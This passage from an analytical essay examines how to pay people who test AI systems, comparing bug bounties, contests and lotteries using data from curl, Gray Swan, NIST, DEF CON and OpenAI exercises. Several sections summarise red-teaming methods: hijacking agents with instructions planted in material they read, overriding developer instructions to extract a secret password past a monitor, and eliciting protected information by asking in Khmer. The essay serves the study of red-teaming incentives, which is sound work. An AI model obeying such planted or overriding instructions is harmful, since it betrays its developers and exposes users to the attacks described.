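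A random prize won't bring back hunters who leave because they think the easy bugs are gone, but a new target might, and AI developers supply one whenever they release a new model. Faster replies could also help, because hunters rated slow or missing responses as their biggest challenge, well above duplicate reports and the stress of uncertain income.

### AI-written reports

AI tools have since made it much easier to write a bug report, whether or not the bug is real. HackerOne reports a 76% rise in submissions on its platform, and Oyama and colleagues say Bugcrowd cited a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks.

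This added to the workload of the small team of volunteers at the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data. For years about 15% of the project's security reports led to a confirmed vulnerability, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). In 2025 the share fell to about 5%, so the team had to read about twenty reports to find one vulnerability, up from about seven. If each report takes half an hour to check, that is about ten hours per confirmed vulnerability.

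Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried several ways to curb low-quality AI-generated reports before he gave up on rewards. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that he added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked slightly better, but not well enough. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and its developers blamed the rewards for encouraging abuse, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

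Other programmes followed within months, for different reasons. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March 2026 because AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them. The pause left Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript, without money for its own rewards, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp increase in reports that show no real security impact, and in May GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each bug.

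On 1 October Google paused most of its open-source programme until 2027. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google described the "vast majority" of automated submissions as invalid. This was one of the two programmes that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison, so its rewards hadn't risen in 2024. Evidently, a programme can attract large numbers of submissions without raising its rewards.

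Platforms that still pay have made submitting harder. Oyama and colleagues list caps on reports from newcomers, permanent bans for mass submission, and refundable deposits that the platform keeps if a report is spam. They warn that such rules also deter good researchers but don't affect criminals, who never use the platform. In their model, a large rise in the cost of taking part shrinks the pool of experts from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search harder, but total searching falls. Whether the company gains depends on how much it spends on checking reports. The sizes of these effects come from the model's assumed values, but an organiser of an AI lottery would face the same trade-off.

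### What happened after curl stopped paying

Stenberg noticed fewer reports in the first two weeks without rewards, but he thought it was too early to draw conclusions because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Curl moved back to HackerOne in March. By April, reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Most reporters had used AI, yet Stenberg considered the quality high. Of the seven reports that week, one described a real vulnerability and many of the others described ordinary bugs.

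Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Copilot or Culprit?* that the confirmed share had recovered to around 16% by then. In October, eight months after the last rewards, curl prepared a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) announced the release beforehand in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

AI tools improved over the same months that curl's reports grew without a bounty, so the growth doesn't show that paying was unnecessary. Reports might have grown even faster with a bounty. Liu and colleagues found a similar improvement elsewhere when they examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Among the reports involving AI that maintainers ruled on, the share found valid rose by about five percentage points per quarter from 2024 to 2026. Some skilled people may also have left curl without anyone noticing. Oyama and colleagues note that Stenberg acknowledged,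 months before the bounty ended, that even reducing the reward would put off some professionals.

Junk reports would affect a lottery for AI testing mainly by making it more expensive to run. The organiser has to check every submission before awarding a ticket, and at curl's 2025 success rate, the ten hours of checking needed to find one valid report would cost far more than a ticket worth 25 cents. A small lottery might attract less junk than a bounty, but only because it pays less. If one junk report in twenty is accepted as valid, each one earns its sender an average of $25 from a $500 bounty, or about a cent from a 25-cent ticket. People who overestimate small chances, or who can generate reports for almost nothing, may still send junk.

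Valid reports from automated searches could be a bigger problem for retention. Suppose fifty testers each file one valid report in a month, giving each a 2% chance of winning the prize. If someone else then files 150 valid reports using AI agents, that person has a 75% chance and each of the fifty has 0.5%. The organiser gets four times as many valid reports for the same prize, but the fifty testers have much less reason to come back.

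## What AI red-teaming exercises have paid, and how much work they got

AI developers and public bodies have paid red-teamers by the session, by the successful attack and by rank, and some have paid nothing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises with human testers. It lists 12 as paying money and two as relying on other incentives, and doesn't classify the rest. The payments it describes range from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals.

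The $38 payment comes from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study of people in South Korea who had experienced being stereotyped. Twenty of them had 45 minutes each to try to get harmful answers from chatbots, and only one stopped early. They made 82 attempts and 52 succeeded, so each success cost about $15. They rated the task high on effort. A 45-minute session shows little about whether they would have come back the next week.

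### Contests

Contests get many more attempts for the money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest on Gray Swan's platform, sponsored by AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. The prize pool was $40,000. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, an average of 585 each, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The prizes cost about 15 cents per attempt and $4.63 per success. Paying 25 cents for every attempt would have cost about $68,000.

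Each attempt in this contest was a single exchange with the agent, so it probably took much less time than an attempt in the Korean study, which averaged nearly seven exchanges. Participants could also reuse an attack that had worked on one model against the other twelve, and Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. A lottery with one ticket per success would therefore have given many tickets for small variations on one idea.

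The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the contest, so people who kept going were still finding attacks that worked. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pay for persistence. But Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. If a lottery gave one ticket per success, most tickets would go to the same few people who would do well in a contest.

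Some contests give most of the money to one winner. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the top scorer won $8,000 of the $14,600 in ranked prizes, and seventh place won $250. The organisers also offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which a rival could take over by finding a shorter one. In Microsoft's contest, described in *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few others solved. In total, 621 people registered to compete for a pool of $10,000. Rules like these give testers a reason to continue after their first success and to try problems that others find difficult. A lottery with equal tickets would give them no reason to choose the harder problems.

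A larger contest seems to have included a random draw. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists a $171,800 prize pool for four weeks in March and April 2025, with new targets every week. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest as an open competition for money, and Feffer and colleagues put participation at 1,000 or more. An announcement, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, also offered five Apple laptops and said readers could "increase chances by inviting friends".

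If the laptop giveaway was a lottery, it is a closer precedent than the gift box for players of the Gandalf game. But people earned extra chances by recruiting rivals, not by finding failures, and the laptops were in addition to the ordinary prizes. The announcement doesn't include how people qualified or how many entered, so we can't tell from it whether the laptops led people to do more work.

### How many people drop out

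Many of the people who register for an exercise may never take part. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* (Bozdemir and Bertollo) describes a ten-day contest run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 (43%) were active. Those 217 include everyone who tried the challenges, some of whom may have left after the first day.

The published figures from the 2024 national pilot in the United States don't show how long people worked without pay. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled in the online exercise, which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST, the US standards institute, in September and October. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join. They don't say how many of the 457 tested anything, or how many continued to the end. A participant's blog post, *Red Teaming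 2*, gives a total of over 500 participants.

The participants tried to make three AI applications reveal television spoilers, give unsuitable food advice or invent travel information. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* encouraged them to test each scenario several times and didn't mention payment. NIST (2025) later reported that its reviewers had labelled 508 conversations from the pilot. That is barely more than one per enrolled red-teamer, even though the total includes automated tests and conversations with ordinary users. But NIST may not have labelled every conversation, so the figure doesn't show that few people took part.

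Organisers rewarded the best red-teamers with an invitation to a follow-up event in Virginia, choosing the team from the 30 top scorers. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, around 40 researchers took part and found 139 new ways past the safeguards of leading AI systems in two days, or about 3.5 each. Most of them had already done well in the online round, so their output doesn't show what an ordinary unpaid crowd would do.

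| Exercise | Reward | People | Duration | What is known about drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean stereotype study | $38 each | 20 | 45 minutes | One person stopped 10 minutes early |
| Gray Swan contest | $40,000 prize pool | 464 participants | 3 weeks | No figure |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box | Contest | 504 registered | 10 days | 57% were never active |
| NIST pilot, online | Invitations for top scorers | 457 enrolled | Within two months | No figure |
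| NIST pilot, in person | No money | About 40 | 2 days | No figure |

None of these figures shows whether people come back for another exercise. Gray Swan may have the best data on this, because it runs repeated contests on the same platform. Its *Proving Ground* offers new challenges every Wednesday, partly to keep testers in practice between larger competitions. For someone planning a lottery, a list of which accounts returned each week would be more useful than registration counts.

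### Bounties and invitations

The 2024 exercise at DEF CON paid bounties for accepted findings and a grand prize for the best single submission. According to the winner's account for CSET, a reviewer's feedback helped keep them searching. After earning a first bounty, the winner submitted a report based on eight prompts that reliably produced false legal information. A reviewer replied that the report had great potential and was close to earning a higher bounty, but needed 20 prompts. The winner wrote 12 more and described the motivation as "both monetary and interpersonal".

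After the reviewer explained what was missing, the remaining work was fairly predictable. A lottery organiser could give the same kind of feedback, but it would take staff time for every promising report, however little the tickets were worth.

AI Village, the group that organised the exercise, argued that rejecting a report causes more trouble in a bounty programme than in a contest. Once contest organisers have awarded the prizes, they don't have to explain to the other entrants why they lost. A researcher who is refused a bounty may appeal or publish the finding immediately. A lottery for valid reports would have the same problem as a bounty. A fair draw would give losing ticket-holders no reasonable grounds for complaint, but researchers whose reports were rejected could still complain that the organiser refused them a ticket.

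Much of the developers' own testing is open only to selected people. OpenAI's public safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers hijacked agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, among other problems. It excludes jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers have to apply. The public bounty's announcement doesn't list reward amounts.

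Anthropic also took applications when it recruited outsiders to test its safeguards. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it invited 405 people, mostly through a public announcement. Applicants described their experience and answered open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, graded the answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the applicants with the highest scores.

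Selecting participants would help a lottery by limiting how many people compete for a fixed prize, but it would also weaken the case for a lottery. A company that has already chosen 50 capable people could pay them for their time and would have only 50 sets of payment details to process.

### A bounty shared among successful testers

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that combined guaranteed pay with a bounty. The researchers had trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to keep following its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, for example by asking for a secret password. They hired 127 remote workers in the United States, with education ranging from high school to a PhD, to attack three systems: the model before this training, the model after it, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its answers. Each worker got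 ten targets, each pairing one system with one of 19 types of task.

OpenAI added $30 to a target's bounty for each worker assigned to it. Most targets had 17 workers, so their bounty was $510. OpenAI divided the bounty among the workers who succeeded, without ranking them or drawing a winner. Guo and colleagues don't say whether the shares were equal, or what happened to the money if nobody succeeded. If the shares were equal, a successful worker on a $510 target would get the full amount if nobody else succeeded, and $30 if all 17 did.

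Guo and colleagues wanted the workers to try hard on difficult targets and to keep successful attacks to themselves. A shared bounty encourages both, because each additional success reduces everyone else's share.

The first three rows of the table show their results. The other rows are calculations that assume equal shares, no payout if nobody succeeds, and 17 workers who each have the same independent chance of success.

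| | Original model | Hardened model | Hardened model with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts by a worker on one target | 33 | 52 | 43 |
| Share of workers' targets on which they succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Average payout to a successful worker | $83 | $225 | $302 |
| Average payout per worker, including those who failed | $30 | $26 | $21 |
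| Chance of being paid if one successful worker won the whole $510 in a draw | 5.9% | 5.2% | 4.2% |

Dividing the success rates by the average number of attempts gives slightly lower rates per attempt than those in the table, probably because Guo and colleagues averaged the rates across targets.

Hardening the model made workers much less likely to earn anything from the bounty. The shared pool made up for most of this by paying more to those who succeeded. If OpenAI had instead paid a fixed $83 for every success, the average payout per worker would have fallen from $30 on the original model to less than $10 on the hardened one, and to about $6 with the monitor. So whenever a developer makes its model safer, a bounty that pays only for success becomes a worse deal for testers unless the developer raises it, as Google did for its most sensitive products.

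In the Gray Swan contest, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the most vulnerable model and 0.5% of the time against the most resistant. A tester would need about 12 attempts per success on the first and 200 on the second.

Adding a lottery could make the wait for a prize very long. Suppose each success earns a 1-in-100 chance of a prize, and a tester attacks ten targets a month with the success rates that Guo and colleagues found. The tester would win about once every 28 months on the original model, once every seven years on the hardened model, and once every twelve years with the monitor.

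A shared bounty is already close to a lottery on a well-defended system, because often just one worker would succeed and get all of it. Drawing one winner from everyone who succeeded on the same target would therefore reduce the chance of being paid only from 7% to 4% with the monitor, compared with a drop from 36% to 6% on the original model.

Guo and colleagues interpret the higher number of attempts on the hardened model as a sign that workers tried harder. Some of the increase is automatic, because workers have no financial reason to continue once they succeed, and early success is less likely on a harder model. Assuming that workers stopped at their first success and that every attempt had the same chance of succeeding, the averages imply that they would give up after about 41 failures on the original model, 56 on the hardened one and 45 on the one with the monitor. So workers do seem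 to have persisted longer on the hardened model, but they didn't persist even longer when the monitor made the task harder again.

This is some of the best evidence that people will keep attacking an AI system when success is rare. It doesn't show that the bounty kept them going, because the workers also received base pay, and no group worked without the bounty. If all 127 workers had attacked ten targets each, there would have been 1,270 attacks, but the results cover 804. Guo and colleagues don't explain the gap. Some workers may have skipped targets or dropped out, or the results may leave out part of the exercise.

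### Reasons other than money

Some people clearly test AI systems for reasons other than money, but the evidence comes mostly from individual accounts. In *Red Teaming 2*, a NIST participant describes finding the follow-up event exhilarating and valuing the chance to meet people from government agencies and AI companies. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, contest participant ndurner was glad to see so many knowledgeable people contribute to safety, and noted that the contest drew more than 600 submissions "despite slim odds of winning".

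Slim odds didn't put those people off, but that is limited evidence for a lottery, because a contest also offers rewards that a lottery doesn't. Gray Swan tells testers that its weekly challenges will build a public record that can help them get hired for well-paid security work. An employer can learn something about a tester's skill from a fifth-place finish out of 600, but not from a lottery win. An organiser who replaced a contest with a lottery would therefore do well to keep the leaderboard.

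Organisers also appeal to people's concern for safety. Feffer and colleagues quote instructions in which Anthropic told red-teamers that their work could help safety measures keep up with AI capabilities. This resembles the appeal to the Teach For India applicants, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on red-teamers.

After each scenario in the NIST pilot, red-teamers filled in a questionnaire about how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort it took and what strategy they used. It didn't cover why they had joined or whether they would do it again, though organisers could easily add those questions.

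No AI red-teaming exercise found so far has randomly assigned testers to different payment rules. The exercises also differ in their targets, length, participants and definitions of an attempt, so comparing their results can't show which rule gets the most work for the money. Finding out would take a trial in which only the payment differed.

### Which searches still need people

A lottery for volunteers makes sense only if they can find failures that software would miss. Feffer and colleagues found five times as many automated methods as human exercises, and the software has become very capable. The $2,000 payments in their review went to professionals who competed against an AI agent at attacking computer systems. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes what appears to be the same study, in which researchers from Stanford and Gray Swan found in December 2025 that purpose-built agents could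 outperform most of the professionals at a fraction of the cost. That study tested ordinary computer networks rather than AI models.

Guo and colleagues also trained an AI attacker against their hardened model. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose steadily with practice. It could learn because a short program could check every result, for example by looking for the secret password in the answer. When a program can detect a failure, a company can run millions of automated attempts, so it has little reason to run a lottery to get people to make a few hundred attempts each.

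Even so, developers still pay people to search for failures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection, which makes Beam, and other leading developers were also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty that the report calls the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date. CrowdStrike put up $100,000 for its own contest in August and opened it to anyone, regardless of skill.

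In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI systems, argues that contests reveal what determined attackers can do against models that already resist the known attacks in standard tests. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of attacks, but a weaker one against using automated attackers that invent new attacks, because CAISI didn't compare the contestants with those.

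People have a clearer advantage over automated attackers when recognising a failure takes knowledge of a language, a profession or a community. The Korean study recruited people who had experienced the stereotypes in question, and Feffer and colleagues note that instructions for human testers more often draw on this kind of expertise. They add that people still write the instructions for automated attackers and check the results. In their simulations of 22,500 automated attacks, 21.7% succeeded when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't, though the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. If people respond similarly, an organiser might find more failures by rewriting the instructions than by changing the prize.

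According to *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), by IMDA, the government agency that ran Singapore's exercise, getting protected information from an AI system in English took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the first simple question worked immediately. IMDA suggests that the model was trained on less Khmer and failed to detect that the question was about the information it was supposed to protect.

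An automated attacker that works in Khmer might have found this failure too, but someone has to think of trying the language and be able to judge the answers. A lottery suits this work, as it suits checking medical advice in forty languages. However, with one ticket per valid report, the Khmer speaker who asked a single question would have the same chance of winning as the English speaker who worked for over an hour.

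## One budget paid out five ways: a worked comparison

To compare payment rules on the same budget, suppose a programme has $48,000 a year for rewards and 200 testers, each of whom files two valid reports a month. It then has $4,000 a month for 400 reports, or $10 per report.

Assume each valid report earns one ticket, which counts in every draw that month and then expires. A winning ticket goes back into the pool and can win again, so the draws are independent.

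| Scheme | Monthly rewards | Testers who get nothing all year | What the others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | $10 for each valid report | 0% | $240 each |
| Large draws | Four draws of $1,000 | 79% | 19% get $1,000, 2% get more |
| Small draws | Forty draws of $100 | 9% | 48% get $100–200, 43% get $300 or more |
| Mixed scheme | $5 for each valid report, plus two draws of $1,000 | 0% | 89% get $120, 11% get $1,120 or more |
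| Contest | $1,000 for each of the four gravest reports | At least 76% | Depends on skill |

The average payment is $240 a year in every row. A tester holds 2 of the 400 tickets, so the chance of winning any one draw is 0.5%. With 48 large draws a year, a tester's expected winnings are 48 × 0.5% × $1,000, or $240, and the chance of losing every draw is 0.995⁴⁸, or 79%. With 480 small draws, the chance of losing every draw falls to 0.995⁴⁸⁰, or 9%. Under the mixed scheme, 89% of testers lose all 24 draws (0.995²⁴) but still receive $120 in guaranteed payments. Limiting testers to one win a month would barely change these figures.

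The contest has 48 prizes a year, so at least 152 of the 200 testers get nothing. If the same four people file the most serious reports every month, they get $12,000 each and the other 196 get nothing. The large draws spread the chances of winning more evenly, but they also pay at most 48 people a year, so a typical tester would wait about four years for a first win.

The large draws save paperwork because the organiser makes at most 48 payments a year, compared with 2,400 if it pays everyone monthly. The mixed scheme loses this advantage because everyone still gets a monthly payment.

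### More testers, better testers, harder work

Suppose a news story brings in 800 more testers who file reports at the same rate. Fixed payments would cost $240,000 a year and the mixed scheme $144,000, so the organiser would have to pay less per report or turn people away. The large draws would still cost $48,000, but testers would get an average of $48 a year and 95% would win nothing, compared with 62% under small draws. The organiser could keep a ticket's value steady by holding one $1,000 draw for every 100 valid reports, but costs would grow as fast as they do with fixed payments.

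Testers also differ in skill. Suppose 20 testers file 11 valid reports a month each and the other 180 file one each, for the same total of 400.

| Scheme | Prolific testers, per year | Occasional testers, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | $1,320 | $120 |
| Large draws | $1,320 on average, 26% get nothing | $120 on average, 89% get nothing |
| Small draws | $1,320 on average, almost nobody gets nothing | $120 on average, 30% get nothing |
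| Mixed scheme | $660 for certain, $1,320 on average | $60 for certain, $120 on average |
| Contest, if prolific testers file all the gravest reports | $2,400 on average | Nothing |

An organiser would most want to keep the prolific testers. With large draws, about a quarter of them would win nothing all year after each filing 132 valid reports.

The time a report takes matters even more than the tester's skill. If a report takes 15 minutes, $10 is equivalent to $40 an hour. If it takes ten hours, all five schemes pay $1 an hour on average, and with large draws 79% of testers would work 240 hours in a year and win nothing. Probability weighting doesn't make up enough of the difference, because one ticket gives about a 1% chance of winning $1,000 that month, which the standard formula values at $37, or less than $4 an hour. At $10 an hour, the whole budget would pay for only 480 ten-hour reports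 a year, so the programme would depend on people who would do the work anyway.

### Second accounts and shared prizes

*Private, Fair, and Verifiable Aggregate Statistics for Mobile Crowdsensing in Blockchain Era* (2020) lists several ways to cheat in crowdsensing: copying other people's data, submitting the same data twice, and inventing identities to submit more copies. Testers could do all of these, and the ticket rule affects which is most profitable.

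If every person gets one ticket, the obvious cheat is to open more accounts. The United States had a similar problem with its lottery for H-1B visas, in which employers enter the foreign workers they want to hire. Each registration used to count separately, so a worker with several registrations had a better chance. The government then began selecting by person, and Federal Register's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) covers the passport requirement that went with the change. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, gives the results:

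| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For people with several registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, last year of the old rule | 758,994 | 408,891 (54%) |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 (10%) |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 (2%) |

Some of those workers presumably had several genuine job offers, so not all the extra registrations were attempts to cheat. But nearly all the extra registrations disappeared once they stopped improving anyone's odds. By 2026 the average was 1.01 registrations per person, according to USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026).

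An AI company could check identification only for winners, rather than inspecting 200 passports. If it announced in advance that the identification must match the name on the account, accounts under invented names couldn't collect prizes, and the company would make at most 48 checks a year. A tester could still open accounts in friends' names.

Giving one ticket per report removes the reason to open more accounts. The table shows what happens to four reports under different rules.

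| Ticket rule | All four reports from one account | One report from each of four accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket per person | 1 ticket | 4 tickets |
| Square root of the number of reports | 2 tickets | 4 tickets |
| One ticket per report | 4 tickets | 4 tickets |
| Square of the number of reports | 16 tickets | 4 tickets |

Under the square-root rule, a growing crowd hurts each tester less, but testers have a reason to open second accounts. The squared rule encourages them to share an account instead, since four people can quadruple their odds by filing under one name.

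Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved that only proportional odds avoid both problems. They studied Bitcoin, in which computers compete to solve puzzles for a reward. Their proof assumes that the full prize is always paid out, that names don't affect the odds, and that people care only about their average winnings. If a tester with 4 of the 400 reports had a better than 4-in-400 chance of winning, four people with one report each would gain by combining their reports. If the tester's chance were worse than that, the tester would gain by splitting the reports among four accounts.

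Small adjustments can bring the problem back. Zhao and colleagues found that a participant in their recruitment lottery could gain by splitting into several accounts if the odds were rescaled in a certain way to pay out the full prize.

Even with proportional odds, people who dislike risk may still agree to share their prizes. If ten testers in the invented programme form a pool, their chance of winning none of the year's large draws is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9%, compared with 79% for each of them alone. If all 200 join, everyone gets $240, just as with fixed payments. Chen and colleagues proved that no draw with a single winner can prevent both pooling and second accounts when people dislike risk. They see the popularity of Bitcoin mining pools as strong evidence that most miners dislike risk.

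Sharing prizes does the organiser little direct harm, but it undoes the gamble meant to motivate people. In the same model, people who enjoy risk have no reason to pool, so testers who form pools would probably prefer fixed payments.

### Split, copied and machine-written reports

The Bitcoin proof assumes that the organiser can measure work accurately. Counting reports is a less accurate measure than counting puzzle solutions, because a tester can turn one failure into five reports, while a computer can't multiply a solution that way.

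This happened at the 2024 DEF CON exercise, where 495 people prepared 200 reports on a language model called OLMo and earned $7,400, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). The reviewers wanted evidence of systematic failures and offered $500 for each. During the first day they added a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, but participants sent in so many jailbreaks that the reviewers stopped paying the $50 for them by the end of the day.

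Yet the small bounty also did some good. One security engineer started with single jailbreaks, then learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments and the later, stricter rule. This counts in favour of the mixed scheme, which pays testers something while they learn.

A lottery organiser could copy the DEF CON ratio by giving one ticket for a single example and ten for a systematic failure, with a monthly limit on tickets for single examples. Reviewers would then have to judge which reports show systematic failures. McGregor and colleagues describe judging each report as a "mini-peer review".

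Testers can also copy someone else's report by rewording it. McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing successful reports, partly so that reviewers spend less time explaining the rules and identifying duplicates. But attackers could exploit the published failures until the developer repairs them. Publishing only a short title for each failure might be a reasonable compromise.

AI may not be reliable enough to screen out machine-written reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested GPT-5 and two other models on 9,942 published bug reports. The models did well on valid reports but often accepted invalid ones. Newer models may do better, but an organiser should test them on invalid reports before relying on them.

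AI testing has an advantage here over ordinary bug hunting. At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't invent a failure or hide the attempts that hadn't worked. A company can require testers to use a similar system and can automatically rerun each reported prompt. People would still have to decide whether a failure was serious and new.

### What checking costs, and when to do it

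Suppose one submission in five is valid, as in Bugcrowd's old count, and checking each submission takes half an hour at $40 an hour. The organiser then spends $100 on checking per valid report, ten times the reward.

If about 5% of submissions were valid, as at curl in 2025, checking would cost $400 per valid report. Curl had more reason to accept such a cost. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post about curl's bounty, reports only about two submissions a week and an average payment of more than $1,100 per real vulnerability since 2019. For a programme paying $10, the choice of payment scheme matters less than the share of submissions that are valid.

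A lottery could reduce checking, because the organiser can hold the draw first, check only the reports drawn, and draw again whenever one is invalid. Every valid report still has the same chance of winning. If one in five reports is valid, the four large prizes would take about 20 checks a month, or ten hours, and the forty small prizes about 200 checks. With fixed payments or the mixed scheme, the organiser would have to check all 2,000 submissions, which would take 1,000 hours.

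But the organiser wants the reports so that it can repair the failures, and it has to read them to do that. Testers would also wait longer for the feedback that helped people improve at DEF CON. Checking reports after the draw therefore works best if automatic reruns can already separate most of the real failures from the junk.

### Waiting for better odds

Extra tickets for people who keep losing create another way to cheat. Suppose the organiser multiplies a tester's tickets by the number of months since their last win, starting at one. A tester who files two reports a month without winning gets 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 12), or 156 tickets over the year. A tester who files all 24 reports in December gets 24 × 12, or 288, and has a better chance of winning if the total number of tickets in each draw stays about the same. The organiser would learn about some of the failures 11 months late.

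The risk that someone else will report a failure first discourages this kind of waiting. Luo and colleagues also think crowdsensing volunteers are generally too short-sighted to plan across several rounds of an auction, but people who break systems for fun may be more likely to try.

A safer rule would give testers a flat bonus of one extra ticket for each earlier month in which they filed a valid report but won nothing. Testers would then gain nothing by holding reports back. But each account would get the bonus, so a tester with two accounts could collect it twice, and the organiser would have to check identities again.

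### Proving that a draw was honest

Testers have good reason to want proof that a draw is fair. Verdict recounts how Eddie Tipton, the information security director of a US lottery association, rigged the random number generator of its Hot Lotto game to win the jackpot.

*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a fair way for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, to pick ten committee members from about 100 volunteers. The method would also work for testers. The organiser first publishes a numbered list of entries, the exact formula for choosing winners, and a future source of random numbers that it can't control. When the numbers come out, anyone can repeat the calculation.

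Suppose there are 400 tickets and the random number is 1,234,567. Dividing by 400 leaves a remainder of 167, and adding one makes ticket 168 the winner. A real draw would use a much larger random number, so that every ticket has practically the same chance. If the organiser removed one ticket after seeing the number, the remainder would be 61 and ticket 62 would win. Eastlake therefore insists that nobody change the list after publication. If a winner turns out to be ineligible, the organiser skips that entry and runs the formula again, which suits a scheme that checks reports after the draw. Eastlake also recommends giving people about a week to check the result.

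Random numbers suitable for the lottery are free. In 2025, NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder launched a public service that generates them from quantum measurements. It succeeded in 7,434 of its 7,454 attempts to do so in the first 40 days. Another service, drand, is run by a group of organisations, so no single one controls it.

The work is manageable too. The charity draw described in *Donor lottery details* took three to four hours to plan and run. The organiser assigned 18 donors ranges of numbers in proportion to their shares of a $45,650 pool, and published a hash of the terms, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.

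A later charity draw shows why the organiser should name a backup source in advance. *Announcing an updated drawing protocol* (2019) explains that a US government shutdown had taken NIST's earlier random-number service offline. The organisers switched to earthquake data and promised to keep using it even if the service returned, but they switched back when it did. There is no sign that they meant to favour anyone, but an organiser who can choose between two sources at the last minute gives losers a reason to complain.

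A public draw proves only that the organiser chose fairly from the list of tickets. The organiser could still add fake tickets or reject good reports. Testers can confirm that their own tickets are on the list, but an outside auditor would have to check that the other tickets match real reports.

### A trial of the proposal

A trial could randomly assign testers to fixed payments, large draws or the mixed scheme. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) offers a good model. The researchers recruited 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find 20 spelling errors in an article. Everyone saw the same advertisement and learned about any bonus only after accepting the job, so the bonus couldn't affect who joined. The researchers also compared how many people finished in each group and found no significant difference.

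Workers who could earn a $1 bonus for good work found 1.3 more errors than those without a bonus, but so did workers who got the extra dollar regardless of quality. A lottery that paid more on average could likewise seem to work because of the extra money rather than the random prizes, so the trial has to keep average pay equal.

Keeping the average payment per report equal across the groups is hard because testers will leave. If half the people in the lottery group left and the prizes stayed the same, the odds would double for those who remained. The organiser should hold one $1,000 draw for every 100 valid reports in the large-draw group and one for every 200 in the mixed group, carrying any leftover reports into the next month. Every report would then be worth $10 on average in all three groups.

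Ho and colleagues found that bonuses improved quality only on tasks where people could do better by working harder. A pilot should therefore check whether testers who search longer find more failures.

One main outcome would be the number of new, valid findings per dollar, including the cost of checking. If the lottery attracted more junk and the valid share of reports fell from 20% to 15%, each valid report would cost $143 instead of $110, assuming the same reward and the earlier checking costs. Reviewers shouldn't know which group a report came from. They should also judge duplicates separately within each group, so that a report isn't rejected because another group found the same failure first.

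The other main outcome would be retention after six months, which the organiser should measure by logged searching in the sixth month rather than by valid reports. Six months is long enough to test people's patience, because at two reports a month, about 89% of the large-draw group would have won nothing by then.

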